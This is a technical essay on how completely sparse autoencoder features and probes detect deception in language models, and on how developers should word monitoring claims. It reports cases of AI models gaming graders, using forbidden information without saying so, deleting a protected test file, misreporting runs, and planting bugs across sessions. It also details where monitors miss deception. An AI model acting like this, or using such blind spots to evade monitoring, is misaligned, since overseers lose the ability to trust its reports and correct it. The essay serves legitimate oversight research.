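| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
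| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row is too optimistic, because picking the best of 16 probes after seeing the results raises the score even if the differences between them are partly luck. Luck can't explain all of the differences, because the probe that scored best on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, though some of that information may have been specific to the dataset.

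The probes' scores for the 16 types fell into four groups, so the types didn't correspond to 16 separate concepts either. The two largest groups had six types each. In one of them, which included evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, the average correlation was 0.85. "Counterfeit" was in its own group, although to a person it seems much closer to forgery than a white lie does. An auditor who assigned one feature to each familiar kind of deception could therefore have several features for one of the model's categories and none for another.

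### Features and activations on the same lies

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compare SAE features directly with ordinary activations. They trained probes on both, using the same layer of Gemma 2 27B and 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The SAE probe could use all of the SAE's features, about 131,000 in total. The results below are for a standard linear probe on four other kinds of lie.

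| What the model lies about | AUROC, activations | AUROC, SAE features | Coverage, activations | Coverage, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful setting | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

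The probe on ordinary activations does almost as badly as the one on SAE features, so the SAE isn't the main problem. Coverage is lower with SAE features in all four rows, but both probes used a fixed threshold, and a better threshold for the SAE probe might close some of the gap. An AUROC of 0.67 implies that even the 93% coverage comes with many false alarms.

A score of 0.31 means the probe gives the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie in about 69% of pairs. The effect was stronger in another model, Mistral Small 3.1, where the same kind of probe scored 0.13 to 0.14 and caught at most 1% of these lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in roughly the opposite way to a direct fabrication. They also acknowledge that differences between their training and test data probably contribute. Such a denial resembles a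 safety refusal, so the probe may have learned to treat cautious language as honest.

Training on more types of lie didn't solve the problem in this study, because the full mixture did not give the best result on any of the four tests. The probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues did transfer to lies unlike those in its training set, but it learned from about 163,000 examples instead of 1,000. It is also a small neural network that combines information from many tokens and six layers of the model. Its success suggests that different lies have enough in common for one detector to find them, given enough varied examples. It is weaker evidence that a single SAE feature would be enough, because a feature is only one direction in one layer.

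## Can better training make one feature cover its concept?

The standard SAE objective doesn't reward a feature for firing on every case of a concept, so gaps like those in the deception features are unsurprising. Researchers have proposed several changes to the training, most of which target absorption, and have tested them mainly on features that detect a word's first letter.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

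In the earlier example of absorption, with a general concept $p$ and a specific concept $c$, the general feature's encoder detects $p - c$ but its decoder adds $p$. The simplest remedy is to make each feature use the same direction in its encoder and decoder (*tied weights*). The general feature would then need the direction $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$ to stay inactive on $p + c$. On an input of $p$ alone, it would return $0.5p - 0.5c$, a squared error of 0.5, whereas the ordinary SAE had no error.

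Tying the encoder's weights to the decoder's works in toy models. On the four-concept data that had produced absorption in an ordinary SAE, an SAE with tied weights recovered all four concepts. It also recovered ten concepts packed into nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect. This makes sense, because an encoder with its own weights can cancel some of the cross-talk between overlapping directions.

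Those toy SAEs used a penalty on activity. In a Top-K SAE, tied weights don't stop a stronger feature from taking a weaker one's place. This can happen, for example, when only one feature may be active and the dictionary holds both a general feature and a merged one.

| Input | General feature, direction $p$ | Merged feature, direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ | Feature that stays active |
|---|---|---|---|
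| $p$ | 1 | 0.71 | General |
| $p + c$ | 1 | 1.41 | Merged |

The general feature never fires when $c$ is present, even though both reconstructions are exact and every encoder matches its decoder. The letter features in Top-K SAEs for Gemma-2-2B often seem to fail in this way.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the objective instead. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the main part of the loss is

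$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the general feature is in the smallest dictionary and the merged feature is only in the larger ones. If the general feature does not fire on $p + c$, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the general feature fires, the error is 1. Absorption still reduces activity in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

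Bussmann and colleagues show the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general feature for female words still fired on both names.

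On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs were compared with several other types, including BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features over a batch. These results are at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer, a modest increase for such a large drop in absorption. Shi and colleagues add that in SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs, absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries except in Matryoshka SAEs.

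The improvement was much smaller on GPT-2. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 46% for concept families, counting partial absorption, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. For first letters, complete absorption was higher for the Matryoshka SAE than for BatchTopK. The model, dictionary size and L0 all differed from those in the Gemma experiment, so it is unclear why the advantage shrank.

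### Dictionaries that are too narrow

The smallest nested dictionary is prone to what Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call *feature hedging*. In *Feature Hedging*, they found that an SAE with too few features for all the concepts mixes correlated concepts into the features it has.

The toy data from the absorption experiment shows why. The general concept occurs in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Now give the SAE a single feature with tied weights and direction $\cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$. Its average squared error is

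$$0.3 - 0.2\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

A pure general feature has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when $\theta$ is 13 degrees and the direction is $0.97p + 0.23c$. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on such data, the specific concept's share of the direction was also about a quarter of the general concept's. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixed feature fires no more often than the pure one.

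How this harms a monitor depends on how the concepts are related. In this example, the mixed feature still fires on every case of the general concept. If $c$ can also occur alone, the feature may fire there, which lowers precision. If $c$ rarely occurs with $p$, the feature picks up a *negative* amount of $c$ and fires more weakly when both are present. A deception feature trained on text where recipes are almost always honest might therefore respond less to a deceptive recipe.

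Absorption and hedging call for opposite changes to the dictionary.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few features | Pressure to reconstruct with too few features |
| Part of the feature affected | Encoder and decoder differ | Both change in the same way |
| Gets worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

Tied weights don't prevent hedging, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how much of the new features' directions disappeared from the old features. They compared this with an SAE trained for equally long without the added features. In one case, an old feature for the HTML attribute "rel", which is used to link stylesheets and other files, lost its stylesheet component to a new feature for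 stylesheets in web pages. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but even SAEs with 65,536 features had some.

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they hedge more. Hedging adds specific concepts to a general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by giving each dictionary's loss its own weight. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave a nearly perfect SAE.

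No single weight worked when the specific concepts occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general concept's cases. At the best compromise, the general feature still hedged slightly towards the most common specific concept and lost some cases of the rarest to absorption. If deception behaves like this, the remaining gaps would be in its rarest forms, which are also the hardest to include in a test set. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption stayed low.

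### Too few active features

Like width, L0 (the average number of features active per input) can make an SAE mix concepts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 correlated concepts, with an average of 11 present in each sample, and trained SAEs with different values of L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the concepts exactly. At 5, every feature contained parts of other concepts. At 18, the SAE mixed concepts too, but many features were correct.

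They then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one they built from the true concepts and limited to the same L0. The one built from the true concepts had a mean squared error of 4.88 and the trained one had 2.73, so choosing between them by reconstruction would reject the correct dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it.

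If an SAE's L0 is too low early in training, the wrong features it learns are hard to fix later. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least on average, because features that mix the same concepts point in similar directions. This method found the right L0 in toy models, and on Gemma-2-2B it agreed with the L0 at which probes restricted to a few features worked best. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Raising it should give cleaner directions and less hedging between correlated concepts, but the letter features in Gemma-2-2B became very imprecise at high L0.

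### Several directions for one concept

The remedies so far are all meant to fit a concept into a single direction. That is difficult for months, whose representations seem to lie on a circle. If the SAE can use only one feature at a time to represent the month, it needs many directions around the circle, and halving the largest error takes roughly twice as many directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi let one unit of the SAE hold several directions. Their subspace-aware SAE for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions each and keeps the 20 groups that respond most strongly. Once a group is active, it can use all six of its values, so the SAE no longer saves anything by dividing the concept among single features. The main part of the loss is

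$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_*$$

where $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder of group $k$. The second term, the nuclear norm, adds up the strengths of the group's separate dimensions, which pushes the group to give up those it doesn't need.

The table compares this SAE with the best of the three existing types on each measure. All the SAEs have 24,576 directions and 120 active values per token.

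| | Best existing type | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption including partial cases, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Prediction quality using the reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The result for letters is the fairer comparison because Dalili and Mahdavi scored each of the six values separately, whereas for concept families they scored a whole group against single features. With groups of two directions, absorption for families was 43.4%, only slightly better than in the Matryoshka SAE, so much of the gain seems to come from tracking more directions at once.

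A larger unit can also cover more than the intended concept. One GPT-2 group fires on days, months, years and seasons, so a developer who used it to detect weekdays would get false alarms from mentions of months such as April. The developer could tell these apart using the values within the group, but would first have to learn how to read them, usually with labelled examples.

One group doesn't necessarily contain the whole concept either. In Mistral-7B, the researchers found that 77 features in an ordinary SAE responded to month names, compared with only eight groups in their own. When they removed the best month group's directions from the prompt's activations, the probability that the model would continue with a month name fell from 86% to 41%. The group clearly matters, but the model could still use information about months that the intervention hadn't removed. Dalili and Mahdavi prove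 that one group is the best solution for a concept that occurs in isolation, but their proof doesn't cover the mixtures of concepts in real activations.

### A permanent core

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to keep useful features from one training run to the next. It scores feature $i$ on each token by

$$|f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)|$$

where $g$ measures how the model's prediction loss responds to small changes in the activation. A feature scores highly if it is active and its direction matters for predicting the next token. The researchers keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze those features' encoder weights, and retrain everything else from scratch.

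After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 features had survived the last two selections. SAEs built around this core of features had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, though feature descriptions became much less accurate at the lowest L0. A random core of the same size, tried as a check, soon fell out of use during training. The search requires seven training runs, but a developer can then reuse the core with no extra compute. The frozen weights don't fully fix a feature's behaviour, because each run learns new offsets and decoder directions, so the feature's threshold can change.

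This method is poorly suited to rare dangers. The researchers suggest combining a feature's scores across tokens by taking a high percentile, such as the 99th. A feature that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens then scores zero, however important it is when it fires. Deception or sabotage features would almost certainly be that rare in ordinary text, so they would stay outside the protected core.

### A test with known concepts

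These remedies are hard to compare on a language model because nobody has a list of its concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates activations from 16,384 concepts with known directions in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 concepts are present at a time. Many of the concepts are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies like that of dogs and golden retrievers.

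The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 features each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched each feature to the concept with the most similar direction, then used the true labels to calculate precision, coverage and F1.

| Detector | How well it detects concepts | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Best SAE, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs | Intermediate and nearly equal | Intermediate |
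| Matching pursuit SAE | Poor | Best |
| Standard SAE with a penalty on activity | Poor | Poor |
| Linear probes trained on labels | F1 of 0.974 | Not applicable |

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. A matching pursuit SAE picks features one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what is left of the activation. When the researchers made the concepts overlap more, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its features matched the true concepts less well. This is further evidence that low reconstruction error is a poor measure of coverage.

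The probes had a precision of 98.0% and a coverage of 96.8%, so the activations contained almost everything needed to detect the concepts. The SAEs extracted this information less well. As in real models, a higher L0 raised their coverage but lowered their precision.

Even the F1 of 0.88 overstates the Matryoshka SAE's usefulness as a source of safety monitors. It is an average over features, and 4,096 features can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 concepts. The average excludes concepts without a matching feature, and the concept a developer needs to monitor could easily be one of them. The probes have an advantage too, since the researchers tested them on the 4,096 most common concepts.

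SynthSAEBench can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, because every concept in its synthetic data is a direction and its occurrences are known exactly. Success there doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a language model, since the researchers had to guess the number of concepts and how strongly they are correlated, and real activations may have structure that the synthetic data lacks. Synthetic data also can't show whether a language model has one concept of deception or several.

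### How close real models have come

None of these methods has reached full coverage on a real model. In Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparisons, the lowest rate of complete absorption was 4.4%, for the subspace-aware SAE on first letters in Mistral-7B, compared with 17.0% for an existing SAE. Its rate including partial absorption was still 25.9%, down from 66.1%. Eliminating absorption would still leave the cases that a feature misses for other reasons.

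A Matryoshka or subspace-aware SAE may well learn a better deception feature, but tests on letters and word lists don't show how much of the concept that feature would cover.

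## How can coverage be measured, and what may the claim then say?

To measure how much of deception a feature covers, a developer has to test it on labelled cases of deception. The test takes several steps because a single coverage figure may not show which kinds of deception the feature misses or why.

The developer first specifies the details of the SAE, the model version, the tracked feature, the value above which the feature counts as firing, and whether coverage is measured by token or by transcript. Coverage by transcript can be much higher, because a feature that fires on one token of a long transcript has caught that transcript. The developer should make these choices before the final test, because setting the threshold after seeing the results can produce almost any coverage figure.

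### Labelled cases of several kinds

The test set needs several kinds of deception, and each deceptive transcript needs an honest counterpart on the same subject and in the same format. Otherwise, a feature for invoices could be mistaken for a feature for forged invoices. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* draws on a dataset of 3,573 such pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one in which a model hides its objective and one in which it admits it. As the title indicates, 43 features distinguished the two kinds of answer, so even this narrow kind of deception wasn't confined to one feature.

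A stronger coverage claim needs more test cases of each kind. If a feature covers 95% of a kind, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So a developer who wants to claim at least 95% coverage of false test reports, with the usual 95% confidence, needs 59 such reports and no misses. A claim of 99% coverage needs 299 reports and no misses. The cases must also be independent, so sixty rewordings of one lie provide little more evidence than one case.

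### Checking that the feature can fire

A dead feature and a working deception feature in an honest model both produce a log of zeros. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary, and suggest a firing rate below 0.01% as one possible cutoff. A working deception feature could fall below that cutoff on ordinary text because deception is rare there, so the developer has to test it on examples of deception.

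Comparing directions can't measure coverage, because a feature can match a concept's direction without firing for that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small model that represented 22 concepts in eight dimensions and trained SAEs on it. In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 concepts had a feature with a closely matching direction that never fired when the concept was present, compared with two in a good SAE. One cause is that a model can store two concepts in opposite directions. A comparison that ignores the sign then matches the same feature to both, although it fires for only one of them. Bal could still steer the other concept through that feature, so successful steering doesn't show that a feature works as a monitor.

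In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe a low-effort way to screen features. They collect 15 texts on which a feature fires, have a language model write ten similar ones, and measure the share of new texts that activate the feature, which they call its sensitivity. They don't give the model the feature's written description, because adding it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Many descriptions seemed too general.

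They applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor-quality texts don't explain these failures, because human judges in a blind comparison rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Across seven types of SAE, average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

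A high score is weak evidence of coverage, although a low score is a good reason to reject a feature. If a "deception" feature fires only on stories about betrayal, the new texts will also be stories about betrayal, and the feature may score perfectly. The method also requires 15 examples in two million tokens of ordinary text. That requirement and a check on shortened examples excluded 79% of the sampled features and would probably exclude a feature for a model's own deception.

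Another check is to reword the labelled cases. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it, and compares this with how often the feature fires on a paraphrase of some other text. If a deception feature stops firing when someone rewords the lie, its coverage depends on the wording of the test set.

### A worked example

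In a made-up example, suppose a developer has 1,000 deceptive transcripts of four kinds that were not used to choose the features. The tracked feature fires on 700 transcripts. A set of related features catches 180 more, and a probe on the reconstruction error catches another 90. All three miss the remaining 30.

| Kind of deception | Transcripts | Tracked feature | Adding related features | Adding the error probe |
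|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements of fact | 500 | 430 (86%) | 475 (95%) | 495 (99%) |
| Misleading omissions | 250 | 170 (68%) | 220 (88%) | 245 (98%) |
| Forged documents | 150 | 90 (60%) | 135 (90%) | 147 (98%) |
| False reports of test results | 100 | 10 (10%) | 50 (50%) | 83 (83%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 880 (88%) | 970 (97%) |

The developer finds the related features by training k-sparse probes on separate examples and raising $k$ until coverage stops rising for every kind. The developer checks each kind on its own because a small kind barely affects the overall score. A set of features can have high precision and still be incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues left a concept out of an SAE's training data and tried to detect it with combinations of other features, they got 94% precision but only 61% coverage.

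The features now miss 120 transcripts. The developer runs a linear probe on the full activations and reads the transcripts that the probe catches but the features miss. Fifty of the 120 are false reports of test results, so a feature for test results may well have absorbed part of the deception concept. Adding that feature to the alarm would catch more of these reports but also flag many honest ones.

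The probe on the error raises coverage to 97%. The developer separately measures the error's share of the deception signal to determine whether the SAE lost this information. The remaining 30 transcripts may involve deception that isn't readable at this layer, or they may be mislabelled.

Coverage is 70%, 88% or 97%, depending on which detection methods the claim includes. A developer who monitors only the tracked feature in deployment can't quote the 97%, even though the test produced that figure. A claim based on all three methods also covers more than SAE features, because a probe caught the last 90 cases.

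The 70% figure also comes from only one SAE. Suppose the developer repeats the selection and the test on SAEs with four other combinations of seed and dictionary size, and the best single feature in each covers 41%, 58%, 66% and 73%. The developer should report that range, because it shows how much the original result may depend on the choice of SAE.

### How a missed kind disappears

Overall coverage is an average over the kinds, weighted by how common each kind is in the test set:

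$$\text{coverage} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of deceptive transcripts that belong to kind $k$, and $r_k$ is the coverage of that kind. The tracked feature catches only 10% of false test reports, but leaving them out of the test would raise its overall coverage only from 70% to 77%. If false test reports were rarer, the feature's failure on them would be almost invisible in the overall figure. For example, if a test set of 1,000 deceptive transcripts included 20 false test reports, and the feature caught two of those and 96% of the rest, its overall coverage would be 94%.

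If a feature stays inactive for a month, how much that shows depends on the kind of lie. If the model tells $m$ lies of one kind and the feature's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of them is $(1 - r_k)^m$. That chance is 2% after two false statements of fact, but still 5% after 28 false test reports. A month of inactivity is therefore strong evidence against more than one or two false statements of fact, but it is compatible with more than two dozen false test reports. If the misses have a common cause, such as absorption, the model could tell many more lies without activating the feature.

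### What a wider alarm costs

The developer also runs each alarm on the honest transcripts. Suppose the tracked feature flags 1% of them, the set of features 4%, and the set plus the error probe 9%. In a month with 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive, the alarms would perform as follows.

| Alarm (invented numbers) | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
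|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked feature | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Related features added | 88 | 3,996 | 2.2% |
| Error probe added | 97 | 8,991 | 1.1% |

All of these alarms go off, so the developer can no longer claim that the features were inactive. The claim has to be about what reviewers concluded from the flagged transcripts, and reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 90% of the deceptive transcripts they read, coverage drops from 88% to about 79%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the developer would then have to measure coverage again.

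The coverage figure also depends on the labels, so it doesn't measure coverage of bluffing if the labellers didn't count bluffing as deception. The linear probe was trained on the same labels, so it can also be wrong about what the features miss. When the probe and the features both miss a transcript, only the label shows that they missed it.

The test cases may also differ from deployment in ways nobody thought of. Anthropic describes an example in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers had trained a test model to introduce bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit didn't detect the model, but its deployment monitoring did. A test set of single sessions would contain no examples of this behaviour, so a feature could miss it without lowering the measured coverage.

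### Three wordings

A developer could describe the same month of monitoring in a narrow, an intermediate or a sweeping way.

| Wording | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "This feature of this SAE did not exceed this threshold on these inputs." | The log is correct. |
| "We found no deception on these inputs, using a monitor with this coverage of each kind we tested." | The labels match what readers mean by deception, the test cases resemble deployment, and reviewers judged the alarms correctly. |
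| "The model was not deceptive." | The monitor also misses almost nothing, and deception has no important kinds outside the test. |

Anyone with the log can check the narrow wording, but a reader learns almost nothing about deception from it. The intermediate wording adds premises that a developer can test and improve, for example by collecting more kinds of deception or by having a second team label the transcripts. A reader can also use it to work out how much risk remains. If about 100 of the month's transcripts would normally be deceptive, a monitor with 88% coverage leaves about 12 unflagged.

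A coverage test can't by itself establish that a model is not deceptive, because it can't include kinds of deception that nobody has thought of. A developer who wants to make that claim needs other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour or an argument that its training gave it no reason to deceive. Even then, it would be more accurate to give a probability than to rule out deception entirely.

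With the numbers from the worked example, a reasonable claim for a month in which reviewers found nothing could read:

> In March, 14 named features flagged 4,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers found no deception in the flagged transcripts. At the same thresholds, these features caught 88% of 1,000 deceptive test transcripts, but only 50% of false reports of test results. We did not test deception that spans several sessions.

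This claim is longer than "the deception feature stayed inactive", but it lets a reader see where the monitor is weak. Someone who plans to let the model run software tests unsupervised would know to ask for another safeguard.

### How developers word their findings

When Templeton and colleagues presented their deception features in 2024, they wrote that many features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not shown any to be useful. Two years later, Anthropic was using such features to assess a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's April 2026 system card, which describes Anthropic's tests, includes a detailed account.

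The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and unsafe behaviour. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training, recorded each feature's highest value on each transcript, and flagged transcripts whose value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. An automated system grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

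So the assessment relied on many features, which increases false alarms. With a threshold at the top 1%, each feature flags about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts. If 50 features (an invented number) fired independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one, which is why so much filtering was needed. The description of the method doesn't include an estimate of how many worrying transcripts the features missed.

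That omission matters little for the pipeline's main purpose, which was to find episodes worth reading. It found several, including one in which a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. That episode is a real finding even if the feature misses other instances of strategic manipulation.

Coverage matters more where Anthropic draws a conclusion from inactive features. In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without saying so. About the search itself, the card says that "no concerning features were active, suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

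This goes beyond the narrow wording to draw a conclusion about the model's intent, although "suggesting" makes the conclusion cautious. The context offers some support, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time, and features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. The SAE could therefore represent cheating in this transcript. But a deliberate attempt to find the answer might have activated other features, or none, and the card gives no coverage figure for such cases.

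Anthropic treated inactive features differently in another episode, in which the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. A tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model was thinking about a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They trusted the tool and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That judgement seems sensible, but they could make it only because a second method had detected something. An SAE could lack a relevant feature for the same reason in cases where no other method detects anything.

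Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the card doesn't apply all its main tools to the same episodes. For episodes where the model concealed its actions, it reports SAE features but not the company's emotion vectors, which are directions for 171 emotions such as desperation. For episodes where repeated failure led to reward hacking, it reports emotion vectors but not SAE features. Peiris proposes running both on every episode, mainly to test whether the emotion vectors miss what matters. This would also help measure the coverage of SAE features, because an episode that only one tool detects may be a case the other missed.

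Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the danger from its models as a whole, make broader claims based on several kinds of evidence. In the pilot report of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying a model in isolation.

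That report also comes close to stating coverage by kind of failure, though it gives judgements rather than measured rates. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks examining Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not expect the investigation to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers hadn't studied.

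By September 2026, Anthropic had switched from SAE features to a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. An AI investigator used it for the white-box analysis in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In one coding session, the model wrote that a strategy had won "in my runs", but the explanations indicated that its activations encoded the fact that it had never run anything. The analysis gives no coverage figure either. It used transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it can't show how often the tool would catch deception that looks normal from the outside.

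The card's summary of internal monitoring is closer to the intermediate wording. Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging or long-horizon strategic deception, which is more careful than saying there were none. A reader would still need to know how often the monitoring finds such behaviour when it is present. Anthropic already publishes detection rates for each test set for monitors that read the model's text, and it could do the same for SAE features.
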